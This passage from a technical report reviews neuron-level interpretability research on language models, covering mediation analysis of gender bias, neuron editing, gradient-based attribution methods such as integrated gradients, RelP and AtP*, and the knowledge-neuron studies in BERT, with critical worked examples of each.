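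Some real interaction therefore seems likely in the larger models. A hidden neuron in a later layer might respond to "man" only when many coordinates of its input have changed, so no single patch would activate it. One could test for interaction by adding up the changes in log-odds separately for each prompt and comparing the sum with that prompt's total change. Vig and colleagues repeated several of their analyses with three other outcome measures and found effects in similar places, but they report the sum and the joint effect of the coordinates only for the ratio.

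The same arithmetic affects their comparison with attention heads. They tested the heads on Winobias prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which a model can continue with "was caring" or "was screaming", and replaced "she" with "he" in the changed prompt. Patching ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small was enough to match the effect of patching all of them, and the first six that the search selected were in layers 4 and 5. Across the GPT-2 models, the separate effects of the heads added up to within about 11% of the joint effect. Vig and colleagues concluded from this that heads work mostly independently, unlike neurons. But the effects on Winobias are hundreds of times smaller. If some heads together raise the ratio by 20%, and they are independent in log-odds, their separate effects add up to about 0.18 instead of 0.20, which is too small a difference to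 be called synergy. The contrast between heads and neurons may be due in large part to the size of the effects.

For BERT-like models, even the finding that effects were concentrated in a few heads depended on the scoring method. These models fill in blanks, so there is no single obvious way to score a two-word continuation, and Vig and colleagues tried six. In BERT-large, the effects looked concentrated under one method and spread out under another, and the total effect on Winobias ranged from 0.30 to 0.95.

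### The same analysis for grammar

Finlayson, Mueller and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, applied the method to subject-verb agreement. They changed the number of the subject and measured the model's preference between the singular and plural forms of the verb. This is a cleaner test than gender bias, because grammar determines which form is right and the outcome doesn't mix a definition with a stereotype. Larger models did not always have stronger preferences for the correct form. The models appeared to use two distinct mechanisms, depending on sentence structure, and relied on similar sets of units for sentences with similar structures. This dependence on structure is a reason for caution about the gender study, whose 17 templates all put the profession at the start of the sentence, as the subject of a simple clause. The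 units that matter in those templates may not matter when "nurse" appears elsewhere in a sentence.

### Gender neurons and general neurons

If particular units carry a bias, editing them might remove it. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) pursued this aim in GPT-2 small, using mediation analysis and two other methods to locate the components responsible for gender bias. Yu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, studied individual hidden neurons in newer and larger models. They also split each attention head into "attention neurons", each of which reads along one direction and writes along another. Llama-7B has 483,328 hidden and attention neurons in total.

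Yu and Ananiadou start with a new dataset, CommonWords, which has 100 words in each of five categories: traits, actions, professions, hobbies and colours. Four prompts per category turn these words into sentence pairs such as "The nurse is a man" and "The nurse is a woman". For each pair they compare the entropy of the two sentences, which is lower when a sentence is more predictable to the model. They report the average difference and the share of pairs in which the male sentence has the lower entropy. They say this share would be 50% without bias. Across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the share ranged from 51.5% to 97.5%.

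This measures a preference for male sentences over female ones, which isn't quite the same as a stereotype. In Llama 2, the male version was more predictable for 97.5% of the trait pairs, and the traits include "nurturing" as well as "ambitious". A model that assigned "man" a higher probability than "woman" in every context would score 100%, while a model with strong stereotypes in both directions could score 50% if the list contained equal numbers of stereotypically male and female traits.

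To find neurons involved in gender bias, the researchers compared two prompts in Llama-7B, "The nurse is a" and "The guard is a". They first ranked units by how much each one raises the log probability of the next word, a measure that favours late layers. They then looked for earlier neurons whose write vectors align with the directions that the important attention neurons read. The method is attribution rather than mediation analysis, because it estimates contributions within one run. Four of the units that ranked highly for both prompts were obviously connected to gender.

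| Unit | Words it promotes when positive | Activation for "guard" | Activation for "nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 11, neuron 17 | "herself", "woman" | −0.04 | 0.15 |
| Layer 14, neuron 6938 | "himself", "male" | 0.18 | −0.06 |
| Layer 18, head 7, attention neuron 56 | "himself", "gentleman" | 0.38 | −0.41 |
| Layer 20, neuron 3114 | "herself", "mother" | −0.03 | 1.09 |

Yu and Ananiadou call these "gender neurons". Llama's neurons are gated, so the same neuron can push towards female words on one input and male words on another, and all four change sign between the two sentences. In their account, the early neurons respond to the profession, attention carries the result to the end of the sentence, and late neurons there raise the probability of "woman" or "man". The table alone can't confirm the order of these steps because it shows activations in unmodified runs. Testing the route would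 require patching an early neuron and checking whether the later ones change.

The same ranking also produced neurons with no apparent connection to gender, which Yu and Ananiadou call general neurons. These are in the first layers, have very large activations, and are active at the start token, a marker that precedes the text. When they set the parameters of two of them to zero, neurons 7003 and 4090 in layer 2, accuracy fell from 63.5% to 31.5% on a reading comprehension test and from 51.9% to 7.5% in arithmetic. The damage is severe, but their claim that editing these two neurons can erase all of the model's capabilities goes too far, since they tested two tasks and the model could still solve some of the arithmetic problems.

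They traced the damage in one sum, "3+5=". The unedited model outputs "8", and the edited one outputs "1". A layer-19 neuron that promotes "eight" had an activation of 3.79 before the edit and 0.48 after it, and two neurons in layers 11 and 12 changed sign. Editing a layer-4 neuron from the "nurse" example changed the activations of those two neurons by an average of 0.8% and did not change the output. An edit in an early layer can thus change the inputs of thousands of later neurons, many of them unrelated to the behaviour the experimenter was targeting.

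Mediation analysis would have excluded the general neurons. Llama processes text from left to right, so nothing at the start token can depend on a later word. A neuron there has the same value whether the sentence continues with "nurse" or with "man", so its natural indirect effect for that change is zero. The attribution method ranked these neurons highly because it gives high scores to large contributions to the prediction, whether or not those contributions differ between the two words. Using more examples didn't help, as both neurons were still among the ten most important on average over 1,000 CommonWords sentences.

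Yu and Ananiadou's editing method therefore removes such neurons. They collect 150 candidates, exclude those that matter mainly at the start token, mask the rest one at a time, and keep 50 based on the effect on CommonWords and arithmetic problems. They then edit these 50 and test the result on other datasets. The StereoSet score in the table below is higher when a model prefers meaningful sentences to nonsense and chooses stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences equally often. The WinoGender gap is the difference in entropy between paired sentences.

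| Llama-7B | StereoSet (higher is better) | WinoGender gap (lower is better) | Reading comprehension | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 58.5 | 0.95 | 63.5 | 51.9 |
| Their 50 units | 61.6 | 0.81 | 63.5 | 52.0 |
| 50 neurons with the largest activations | 62.8 | 1.16 | 31.5 | 7.2 |
| 50 units from the ranking without the filter | 70.4 | 0.73 | 28.5 | 2.0 |
| Fine-tuning on reversed stereotypes | 65.3 | 0.63 | 55.5 | 54.2 |

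The filtered edit barely affected the model's abilities, but it also changed the bias only slightly, and in Llama 2 it didn't change the StereoSet score. The preserved arithmetic is weak evidence that the edit was precise, because arithmetic was one of the criteria for selecting the neurons, though the reading test was not. Fine-tuning reduced both bias and reading comprehension more than the filtered edit did. The comparison doesn't include an edit to 50 random units from the same layers, which would have been a useful control.

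A bias score can be misleading on its own, because a model too damaged to process a pair of sentences may also show little preference between them. In the table, the unfiltered edit reduced bias more than the filtered one by both measures, but left the model barely able to do arithmetic. Vicuna, a chat model based on Llama, is a more extreme case. Editing the 50 neurons with the largest activations cut its WinoGender gap from 1.16 to 0.13, but its accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 73.2% to 22.8%.

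### Feminine, masculine and neutral neurons

Vig and colleagues treated gender-neutral language as a side experiment. You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026), in *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, gave it equal status with feminine and masculine language and looked for neurons linked to each category in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They built two datasets. InclusiveGender has 8,600 sentences per category, which GPT-4o wrote around terms such as "adwoman", "adman" and "advertising executive". GCGender has 4,176 sentences in total and combines existing sentences about men and women with neutral rewrites by a Llama model.

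They select hidden neurons by activation statistics. One of the three measures is a standardised difference in means,

$$d_g = \frac{\mu_g - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_{\text{rest}}^2)/2}},$$

where $\mu_g$ and $\sigma_g^2$ are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation on sentences of category $g$, and the other two symbols refer to the remaining categories together. The second measure compares how often the activation is positive, and the third is the difference in means relative to the size of $\mu_{\text{rest}}$. A neuron belongs to a category if it scores highest there and passes a set of thresholds. This first step is purely correlational. It also counts a neuron as active only when its activation is positive, although a gated neuron can do as much with a negative one.

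The selected neurons are mostly in the early layers. For InclusiveGender, 47% are in the first six layers of Llama 3.1 and 78% in the first six layers of Qwen 2.5. This resembles the early peak in GPT-2 and may have a similar explanation. The sentences in each category contain different words, such as "she" and "they", so early neurons that respond to particular words would pass the selection whether or not the model uses those neurons to choose its own words.

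You et al. then run a causal test. They ask the model to rewrite a sentence in a given form, such as feminine, and mask the neurons of the other two categories while it writes. They then count words from three lists of 139 masculine, 127 feminine and 112 neutral terms. The test succeeds if the share of words from the target category stays the same or rises and the other two shares fall. The next table gives the changes on InclusiveGender, in percentage points, compared with the same request without masking.

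| Model and target | Masculine words | Feminine words | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, feminine | −0.04 | +0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 2.5, masculine | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5, neutral | −0.03 | −0.01 | +0.22 |
| Llama 3.1, feminine | −0.33 | +0.89 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.1, masculine | +0.33 | −0.65 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3.1, neutral | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.31 |

Five of the six rows go in the intended direction, but the changes are tiny. In sentences of about 20 words, a rise of 0.17 points means about one extra feminine word every 30 sentences. The largest change, 0.89 points, is about one word every six sentences. For neutral rewrites by Llama 3.1, the intervention reduced the words it should have preserved.

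The test also favours interventions that do very little. On GCGender, masking for a neutral target in Llama 3.1 changed nothing to two decimal places, and You et al. count this as the least leakage of the three methods they compare. Another of the methods, which selects neurons by the entropy of their activation across categories, raised neutral words in Qwen 2.5 by 5.81 points on InclusiveGender. The test counts this as a failure because feminine words also rose, by 0.06 points.

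The effect's sensitivity to the selection thresholds is a further reason for doubt. You et al. varied one threshold at a time on GCGender, with a feminine target. At their chosen settings, the share of feminine words rose by 0.07 points. At 9 of the 13 alternative settings it fell or didn't change, and the results ranged from −0.22 to +0.08. An effect that changes sign when a threshold moves slightly is hard to distinguish from noise, and here too a control with randomly chosen neurons would have helped.

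Human judgements were more favourable. Two annotators each rated 200 rewrites without knowing which method had produced them. They judged that 85% and 87% of the rewrites had the requested gender without masking, and 99% and 94% with masking. One annotator found that masking preserved the meaning slightly more often, while the other found that it did so less often, in 86% of cases instead of 93%. The annotators could consider the whole sentence, but the word lists treat "actor" as masculine even in a neutral sentence, so the counts may miss some of the improvement.

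Even if the effect is real, it concerns control over wording more than bias. The model is explicitly instructed to write a feminine, masculine or neutral sentence, and following that instruction is not stereotyping. A test of whether these neurons contribute to bias would mask them while the model continues a prompt that leaves the gender open, such as "The nurse said that".

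## Searching for the neurons that matter

Patching every neuron in turn would show which ones matter, but it usually takes too much compute. In Llama 3.1 8B, it would take 458,752 forward passes at each token position for one pair of prompts. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in *AtP* for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model. Researchers therefore use gradients to estimate all the effects at once, then patch only the most promising candidates.

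### The gradient estimate

Let $m(a)$ be the outcome when the model reads the original prompt while the experimenter forces a neuron to $a$. If the neuron's own activation is $a_0$ on the original prompt and $a_1$ on the changed one, its natural indirect effect is $m(a_1) - m(a_0)$. Over a short distance a curve stays close to its tangent, so

$$\mathrm{NIE} \approx (a_1 - a_0)\,m'(a_0).$$

This estimate, called attribution patching, needs three passes through the model instead of millions. One forward pass on each prompt gives $a_0$ and $a_1$ for every neuron. One backward pass, the computation that training uses to adjust weights, gives the derivative for every neuron at every position.

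A neuron scores zero if its activation is the same on both prompts, however strongly it influences the output. It also scores zero if its activation changes but later layers ignore it. Because the neuron acts only through its write vector, the derivative is

$$m'(a_0) = w_k \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial r},$$

where $\partial m/\partial r$ is the gradient of the outcome with respect to the residual stream just after the MLP. Miller and Neo's congruence compares the write vector with the vector of one token. The gradient does something similar but also covers the routes through later layers.

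Kramár and colleagues use a neuron's activation after the nonlinearity, as this report does. Patching the value before or after the nonlinearity has the same effect, but the gradient-based estimate of that effect is better after it. If a neuron is off on one prompt and on in the other, the values recorded after the nonlinearity already include the switch, so it doesn't have to be estimated from the gradient.

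### Integrated gradients

The tangent can still give a wrong estimate when later layers respond nonlinearly. Suppose $m(a) = \min(a, 1)$, so the outcome rises with the neuron's activation up to 1 and then stays flat. If the neuron is at 2, setting it to zero lowers the outcome from 1 to 0, but the gradient at 2 is 0, so the estimated effect is 0. The estimate can also be too large. At $a = 0$ the gradient is 1, so the estimated effect of raising the neuron to 2 is 2, twice the true effect.

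Integrated gradients replaces the slope at one point with the average slope between a reference value $a'$ and the actual value $a$:

$$\mathrm{IG} = (a - a')\int_0^1 m'\bigl(a' + \alpha(a - a')\bigr)\,d\alpha \;\approx\; (a - a')\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m'\Bigl(a' + \tfrac{i}{n}(a - a')\Bigr).$$

In the example, the slope is 1 from 0 to 1 and 0 from 1 to 2. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the true loss. A computer evaluates the sum on the right, called a Riemann sum. With ten steps, the sampled points are 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 2. Four of them lie below 1 and one lies on the corner, where the slope is undefined and the software assigns it 0 or 1, so the result is 0.8 or 1. With 100 steps, the result is 0.98 or 1.

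When Arora and colleagues have pairs of prompts, they use the neuron's value on the counterfactual prompt as the reference. Otherwise, they use zero. The choice matters as much as it does for ablation. With a zero reference, a neuron that signals that an article is due can score highly even though it is equally active before "apple" and "lemon". Dai and colleagues also used a zero reference in the attribution score with which they found knowledge neurons.

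If only one neuron moves along the path, the integral is exactly $m(a) - m(a')$, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. A single patch would give the same value without the extra gradients. The method saves time only when many neurons, such as all those in a layer, move together, because each backward pass then gives the slopes for all of them. Arora and colleagues write the formula for one neuron but report using ten backward passes, which is possible only if many neurons share a path.

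Moving neurons together changes what a score means. Take two neurons $a$ and $b$ that both go from 0 to 1.

| Outcome | Raising $a$ alone | Lowering $a$ alone afterwards | IG score of $a$, both moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $ab$: both are needed | 0 | −1 | ½ |
| $a + b - ab$: either is enough | +1 | 0 | ½ |

The two scores add up to the joint effect of 1 in each row, whereas the effects of single patches don't. But the scores are the same in both rows, so integrated gradients, unlike patching each neuron in both directions, can't distinguish cases where both neurons are needed from cases where either is enough.

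### RelP

RelP, short for relevance patching, modifies the gradient and needs only one backward pass. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) adapted the method from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. Arora and colleagues independently developed the same method and applied it to individual MLP neurons.

The forward pass stays as it was. The backward pass treats some quantities as constants, so that what remains is linear.

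| Operation | RelP's rule |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | Hold the divisor constant |
| SiLU, which computes $z\,\sigma(z)$ | Hold the factor $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ constant |
| Attention | Hold the attention pattern constant (how strongly each position attends to the others) |
| Gate times linear input | Halve the gradient that goes to each |

These rules are meant to ensure conservation, which means that the scores in each layer add up to the same total. Ordinary gradients break this at a normalisation step. Suppose the stream is $(3, 4)$, the normalisation divides it by its length of 5, and the outcome is the first coordinate of the result, 0.6. Scaling the stream doesn't change the outcome, so multiplying each coordinate by its gradient gives scores that sum to zero, in this case 0.384 and −0.384. If the divisor is held at 5, the scores are 0.6 and 0, which add up to the outcome.

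The half rule prevents double counting. If a neuron's activation is the product $gu$, multiplying $g$ by the activation's gradient with respect to $g$ gives $gu$, and doing the same for $u$ also gives $gu$. The two scores add up to twice the activation, and halving each one makes them add up to the activation itself.

For a nonlinearity, holding the factor constant replaces the tangent with a straight line from the origin. If $\min(a,1)$ were one of the network's own nonlinearities, its output at $a = 2$ would be half its input, so the line would have a slope of ½. Multiplying that slope by the activation of 2 gives 1, the correct loss from zeroing, and the calculation takes only one backward pass. But the line is correct only for zeroing. If the experimenter patches in 1.5 instead, the true effect is zero, while RelP predicts a loss of 0.25.

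Holding these terms constant also makes the scores miss some real effects. Entropy neurons work by changing the divisor in the final normalisation, so their scores should be close to zero when that divisor is fixed. The scores also leave out any effect a neuron has by changing which positions an attention head attends to. Actually patching the neuron would detect both kinds of effect.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared estimates with the results of actual patching on 100 pairs of prompts in which the model had to name the recipient of an object. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the ordinary gradient's estimates had a correlation of 0.006 with the patching results, while RelP's had a correlation of 0.956. These figures don't carry over directly to neurons, because each score is summed over all the coordinates of an MLP output. Patching an entire output is a much larger change than patching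 one neuron, and the tangent is least reliable for large changes. Arora and colleagues' work on circuits provides better evidence for neurons, since RelP found smaller sets of them than integrated gradients did.

### Missed neurons

Kramár and colleagues keep the ordinary gradient and correct two situations in which it misses important components. They call the corrected method AtP\*.

One situation arises in attention, which compares a "query" from one position with "keys" from the others and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. When a head gives nearly all its weight to one position, a small change to a key has almost no effect, so the gradient is near zero. Swapping in the key from the other prompt might still redirect the head completely. AtP\* recomputes the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the steps after that. Doing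 this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. It improves the scores of queries and keys but not those of MLP neurons.

The other correction does help with neurons. Suppose a neuron raises the outcome by 2 directly and lowers it by 1.9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by only 5%, it gives −1.995, and the estimated total is 0.005, 20 times smaller than the true effect.

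AtP\* breaks up such cancellations by repeating the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averaging the absolute values of the results. In a 36-layer model, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives 2, and the other 34 passes give 0.005 each. Kramár and colleagues divide the sum by 35, since the neuron's own layer doesn't count, and the score becomes 0.062. The score no longer estimates the effect, but it is large enough to make the neuron a candidate.

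They tested this on all the neurons of Pythia-12B, an open research model, using a prompt that asks for Barcelona's country and replacement values from a prompt about Beijing. The correction greatly improved the ranks of the neurons that the plain estimate had missed most badly. It helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because a cancellation on one prompt often doesn't occur on another. Even the plain gradient estimate found the important components with less compute than the alternatives, which included patching random groups of neurons and narrowing down from large blocks to small ones.

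After ranking the neurons, the experimenter patches the top candidates one by one. This reveals neurons that the estimate overrated but not those it missed. To determine how large a missed effect could be, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the remaining neurons. For each neuron, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper bound on the largest missed effect. The bound assumes that effects roughly add up, so it is less reliable for neurons that act only in combination.

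### Choosing a set

The simplest way to choose a set of $k$ neurons is to take the $k$ with the highest individual scores. Greedy selection instead adds one neuron at a time, choosing the one with the largest effect given those already in the set.

Top-two and greedy selection can differ when other neurons compensate for a removed one. In the earlier self-repair example, neuron A contributes 2 and neuron B adds 1.5 only when A is off. Suppose a neuron C also contributes 0.3. Removing A, B or C alone lowers the outcome by 0.5, 0 or 0.3, respectively, so top-two selection takes A and C and lowers the outcome by 0.8. Greedy selection also takes A first, but then takes B, because removing B now lowers the outcome by another 1.5. The total drop is 2. If A and B were perfect substitutes, however, removing either alone would have no effect, and greedy selection would have no basis for picking either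 first.

Greedy selection also takes a lot of compute. Choosing 100 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B by patching at one position would take about 46 million forward passes. Researchers usually compromise by searching only a short list of good candidates or by recomputing the gradients after each choice.

Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, go further and optimise which neurons to change and by how much at the same time. Their "neurons" are the output dimensions of attention heads. They aim to make a model do a task, such as translating a word into French, without examples in the prompt. They score each neuron by taking the average difference in its activation between prompts with ten examples and prompts with none, and multiplying it by a modified gradient similar to RelP's. The highest-scoring neurons form the starting set. For up to 50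 steps, an optimiser then recomputes the gradients, adjusts the size of each change, and swaps neurons in and out while keeping the number of neurons fixed.

The next table gives the average accuracy with 64 neurons on two groups of six tasks. The answer appears in the prompt for "extractive" tasks but not for "abstractive" ones.

| Model and tasks | Top 64, ordinary gradient | Top 64, modified gradient | Optimised set |
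|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, abstractive | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, extractive | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 3 8B, abstractive | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Qwen 3 8B, extractive | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 4B, abstractive | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B, extractive | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.96 |

Optimisation helps in every row. The modified gradient alone does worse than the ordinary one in three of the six rows. Ernst and colleagues attribute the gain from optimisation to interactions between neurons, and they demonstrate some of these interactions directly by changing pairs of neurons in different layers. But the optimised sets also have a separate strength for each neuron, while the top-64 sets use one scaling factor for all their neurons, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from choosing better neurons. When Ernst and colleagues tested individual neurons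 from the 16 with the highest estimates, some lowered the score of the right answer, which is a good reason to patch candidates before trusting a ranking.

A set of neurons found this way is enough to make the model do the task, but the model may use quite different neurons when it does it by itself.

### Tests of selection methods

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested whether rankings identify components that a model needs. They ranked the rows of all attention and MLP weight matrices in five models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Setting a row to zero removes one output of its matrix. In the MLP's gate and up-projection matrices, this silences a hidden neuron, and in the down-projection matrix, it removes a coordinate of the MLP's output.

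They removed either the lowest-ranked or the highest-ranked rows and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model seems to be choosing among, so lower is better. If a ranking is good, removing the lowest-ranked rows should do little damage and removing the highest-ranked rows should do a lot. They also checked whether each ranking was stable by comparing the one calculated from 8 text samples with the one from 128. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B with 30% of the rows removed.

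| Ranking method | Stability (rank correlation) | Perplexity without the lowest 30% | Perplexity without the highest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Wanda (weights times activations) | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 | 1.40 million |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830.4 | 8.32 million |
| Integrated gradients and LRP combined | 0.945 | 66.1 | 1.54 million |

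Removing the rows ranked least important by the two most stable methods destroyed the model's performance, so a method can give almost the same ranking every time and still be wrong about which rows matter. The attribution-based methods did far better at moderate levels of removal in all five models.

Eswar and colleagues judge an attribution method by the gap between the two perplexities, and LRP is the best by that measure. But guessing uniformly from Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 128,000, so a model at 1.4 million is already useless and one at 8.3 million isn't meaningfully worse. The column for the lowest-ranked rows is more informative, and LRP does much worse than integrated gradients there.

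One of their controls also casts doubt on LRP's choice of individual rows. It removes as many rows from each layer as the real method does, but picks them at random. This raises perplexity from 97.8 to 1,301 for integrated gradients, so the choice of rows matters a great deal there, but lowers it from 830 to 459 for LRP. LRP's success with the lowest-ranked rows in this model may therefore come from choosing the right layers. The test also removes nearly a third of the rows at once and measures general language ability, so a method could do well on it and still fail to find the few neurons behind a specific behaviour.

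Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, looked for such specific neurons. The prompt contains a website's domain name and IP address, and the model has to copy one of them. Their neurons are also output dimensions of attention heads, and they ranked those within a few selected heads in two ways. For the causal ranking, they zeroed each neuron and measured the drop in the log probability of the right answer. For the correlational ranking, they measured, without intervening, how well each neuron's activation distinguishes these prompts from ordinary ones.

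They then trained a detector for such prompts on the top causal neuron's activation. The table gives the detector's AUC, which is the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

| Model | Top neurons in the two rankings | AUC, top causal neuron | AUC, random neuron in the same head | AUC, top causal neuron on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
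| Qwen3.5-4B | The same neuron | 1.000 | 0.727 | 0.535 |
| Qwen3-8B | Same head, different neurons | 0.665 | 0.633 | 0.422 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Different heads | 1.000 | 0.680 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Same head, different neurons | 1.000 | 0.748 | 0.866 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Same head, different neurons | 0.969 | 0.675 | 0.463 |

The two rankings agreed on the top neuron in one of five models, and even there the detector was barely better than guessing on records from another source. Detectors that used all the dimensions of the selected heads kept an AUC of at least 0.971 on those records. The disagreement between the rankings fits Dai and colleagues' finding that a neuron's activity poorly predicts its influence.

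This is weaker evidence about MLP neurons. Ordinary attention heads allow rotations too, so a single output dimension is as arbitrary as a coordinate of the residual stream. A signal along one direction in a head will usually be spread over many dimensions, and two rankings can easily put different dimensions first. The comparison also covers only the top neuron from a single run per model, so near-ties could explain some of the disagreement.

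Kadir and colleagues also ran a greedy search over whole heads. The set it found shared only three to five heads with the 20 they had selected by individual scores, and removing either set did about equal damage. The two procedures used different criteria as well as different search methods, but the result fits the idea that several sets of components can support the same behaviour.

### The selection objection

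Any search through hundreds of thousands of neurons will find some with large effects. Suppose the effects of Llama 3.1 8B's neurons on some outcome were random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, so that no neuron had any particular role. The largest would still be about $4.7\sigma$. The top 100 would average about $3.8\sigma$ and, if their effects are additive, would together shift the outcome by about $380\sigma$. A hundred neurons picked at random would typically shift it by about $10\sigma$.

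An experimenter could therefore report that the selected neurons have nearly 40 times the effect of random ones in a network where no neuron represents a concept. The random control shows that the ranking finds neurons with large effects, but not that those neurons represent a concept. A fairer control would be the top-ranked neurons from an equally thorough search in a setting where there is nothing to find.

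The same objection applies more strongly to optimised interventions, because the optimiser can adjust the strength of each change as well as choose among tens of thousands of neurons. Ernst and colleagues test on new examples, which excludes neurons that worked only by luck on the examples used to select them. Arora and colleagues likewise select neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and evaluate them on 40 other pairs. But an arbitrary mixture of features can also have a reliable effect on new prompts, especially if those prompts follow the same templates as the old ones.

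Miller and Neo picked their " an" neuron for its effect on one pair of prompts. The evidence for its role is convincing because its write vector and its activity on unrelated text, neither of which the search selected for, also support that role.

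## Knowledge neurons: finding, editing and disputing them

In a prominent claim about single neurons, Dai and colleagues proposed that a language model expresses each fact it has learned through a handful of MLP neurons, which they named knowledge neurons. Changing these neurons changes the model's answers, but it is much less clear whether the neurons store the facts.

### The MLP as a key-value memory

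A key-value memory holds pairs of vectors. It compares an input with every key and returns the sum of the values, each weighted by how well its key matches. In an MLP, the rows $u_k$ serve as keys, the write vectors $w_k$ as values, and the activations $h_k$ as weights. Earlier "neural memories" differ mainly in using a softmax, which makes the weights add up to 1. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still gives knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of the layer.

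In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues examined what the pairs contain in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer and retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each neuron most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25, and found at least one for every neuron and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly superficial, such as ending in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers they related more to meaning. For example, one neuron in layer 16 responded to text about television shows.

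For the values, Geva and colleagues ranked the vocabulary by how well each word matched a neuron's write vector. They then checked whether the top word was the one that followed the text that most activated the neuron. This almost never happened in the first ten layers, but from layer 11 the rate rose to 3.5% of neurons, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance.

Neurons also rarely determine a layer's output alone. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any single neuron. A "memory" in this sense links a pattern in the text to a preference among next words, and it need not be a fact. One of the clearest examples promotes "part" after phrases like "owing in large".

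### From a fact to about four neurons

Dai and colleagues write a fact as a triple, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). They count BERT as knowing this fact if it can fill the blank in "The capital of Ireland is ___". Their prompts come from ParaRel, a collection of expert-written templates that express each relation in several ways. They used the 34 relations with at least four templates, which gave 27,738 facts and 253,448 prompts. For each fact, the procedure has four steps.

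1. Put the subject into every template for the relation and leave the answer blank.
2. For each prompt, give every hidden neuron in BERT-base an attribution score at the position of the blank. The score is an integrated gradient with a zero reference and 20 steps, and the outcome is the probability of the right answer.
3. For each prompt, keep the neurons that score more than 0.2 times the highest score.
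4. Keep only the neurons that pass step 3 on more than a set share of the prompts.

The last step should remove neurons that respond to the wording of a particular prompt. The required share of prompts starts at 70%, and Dai and colleagues raise or lower it in steps of 5 points until the facts of a relation have an average of two to five neurons each. The final average is 4.13 neurons per fact, most of them in the top layers.

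That number is weak evidence of how BERT organises facts, because the procedure adjusts the cut-off until the average falls in this range. The relative threshold in step 3 has a similar problem, because the highest-scoring neuron always passes if any score is positive, even when the model hasn't learned the fact and all the scores are tiny.

### Zeroing and doubling the neurons

Zeroing a fact's knowledge neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. Doubling the activations of the high-activation neurons used for comparison lowered the probability by 1.27%.

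The changes are relative, so a drop of 29.03% takes a probability of 0.60 to 0.43, which is often too little to change the model's answer. The combined probability of the other words rises from 0.40 to 0.57. If they all grow in proportion, a runner-up that started at 0.20 ends at 0.29, still below the correct word. It would have to start at about 0.30 to overtake it. The average also gives the same weight to a fall from 0.010 to 0.007, although in that case the model probably didn't give the right answer even before the drop.

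Dai and colleagues also measured the neurons' activation on web texts that mention both the subject and the answer of a fact, with the answer blanked out. The activation averaged 0.485 on these texts, 0.019 on texts that mention only the subject, and −0.018 on random ones. This is useful evidence because the texts played no part in selecting the neurons. However, the blank replaces the answer in the first group and a random word in the second, so a neuron that responds to any missing city name could show the same pattern.

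Individual examples suggest something narrower. The Irish neurons averaged 5.77 on "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" but −0.30 on a sentence about enjoying Dublin as a famed Irish city. Both sentences have a city in the blank, but only the first contains the word "capital", so these neurons may respond to capitals in general.

### Rewriting the write vector

To replace an old answer $t$ with a new one $t'$, Dai and colleagues change the write vectors of the fact's neurons:

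$$w_k \leftarrow w_k - \lambda_1 e_t + \lambda_2 e_{t'}.$$

Here $e_t$ and $e_{t'}$ are the embeddings of the two answers, $\lambda_1$ is 1 and $\lambda_2$ is 8. To limit side effects, they first exclude neurons that at least 10% of the relation's other facts share. They tested this on ten facts per relation, each with a random new answer of the same type, such as another city. The new answer became the top prediction in 34.4% of cases. In another 14.1%, some other answer replaced the old one. The same edit to random neurons removed the old answer in 4.7% of cases and never produced the new one.

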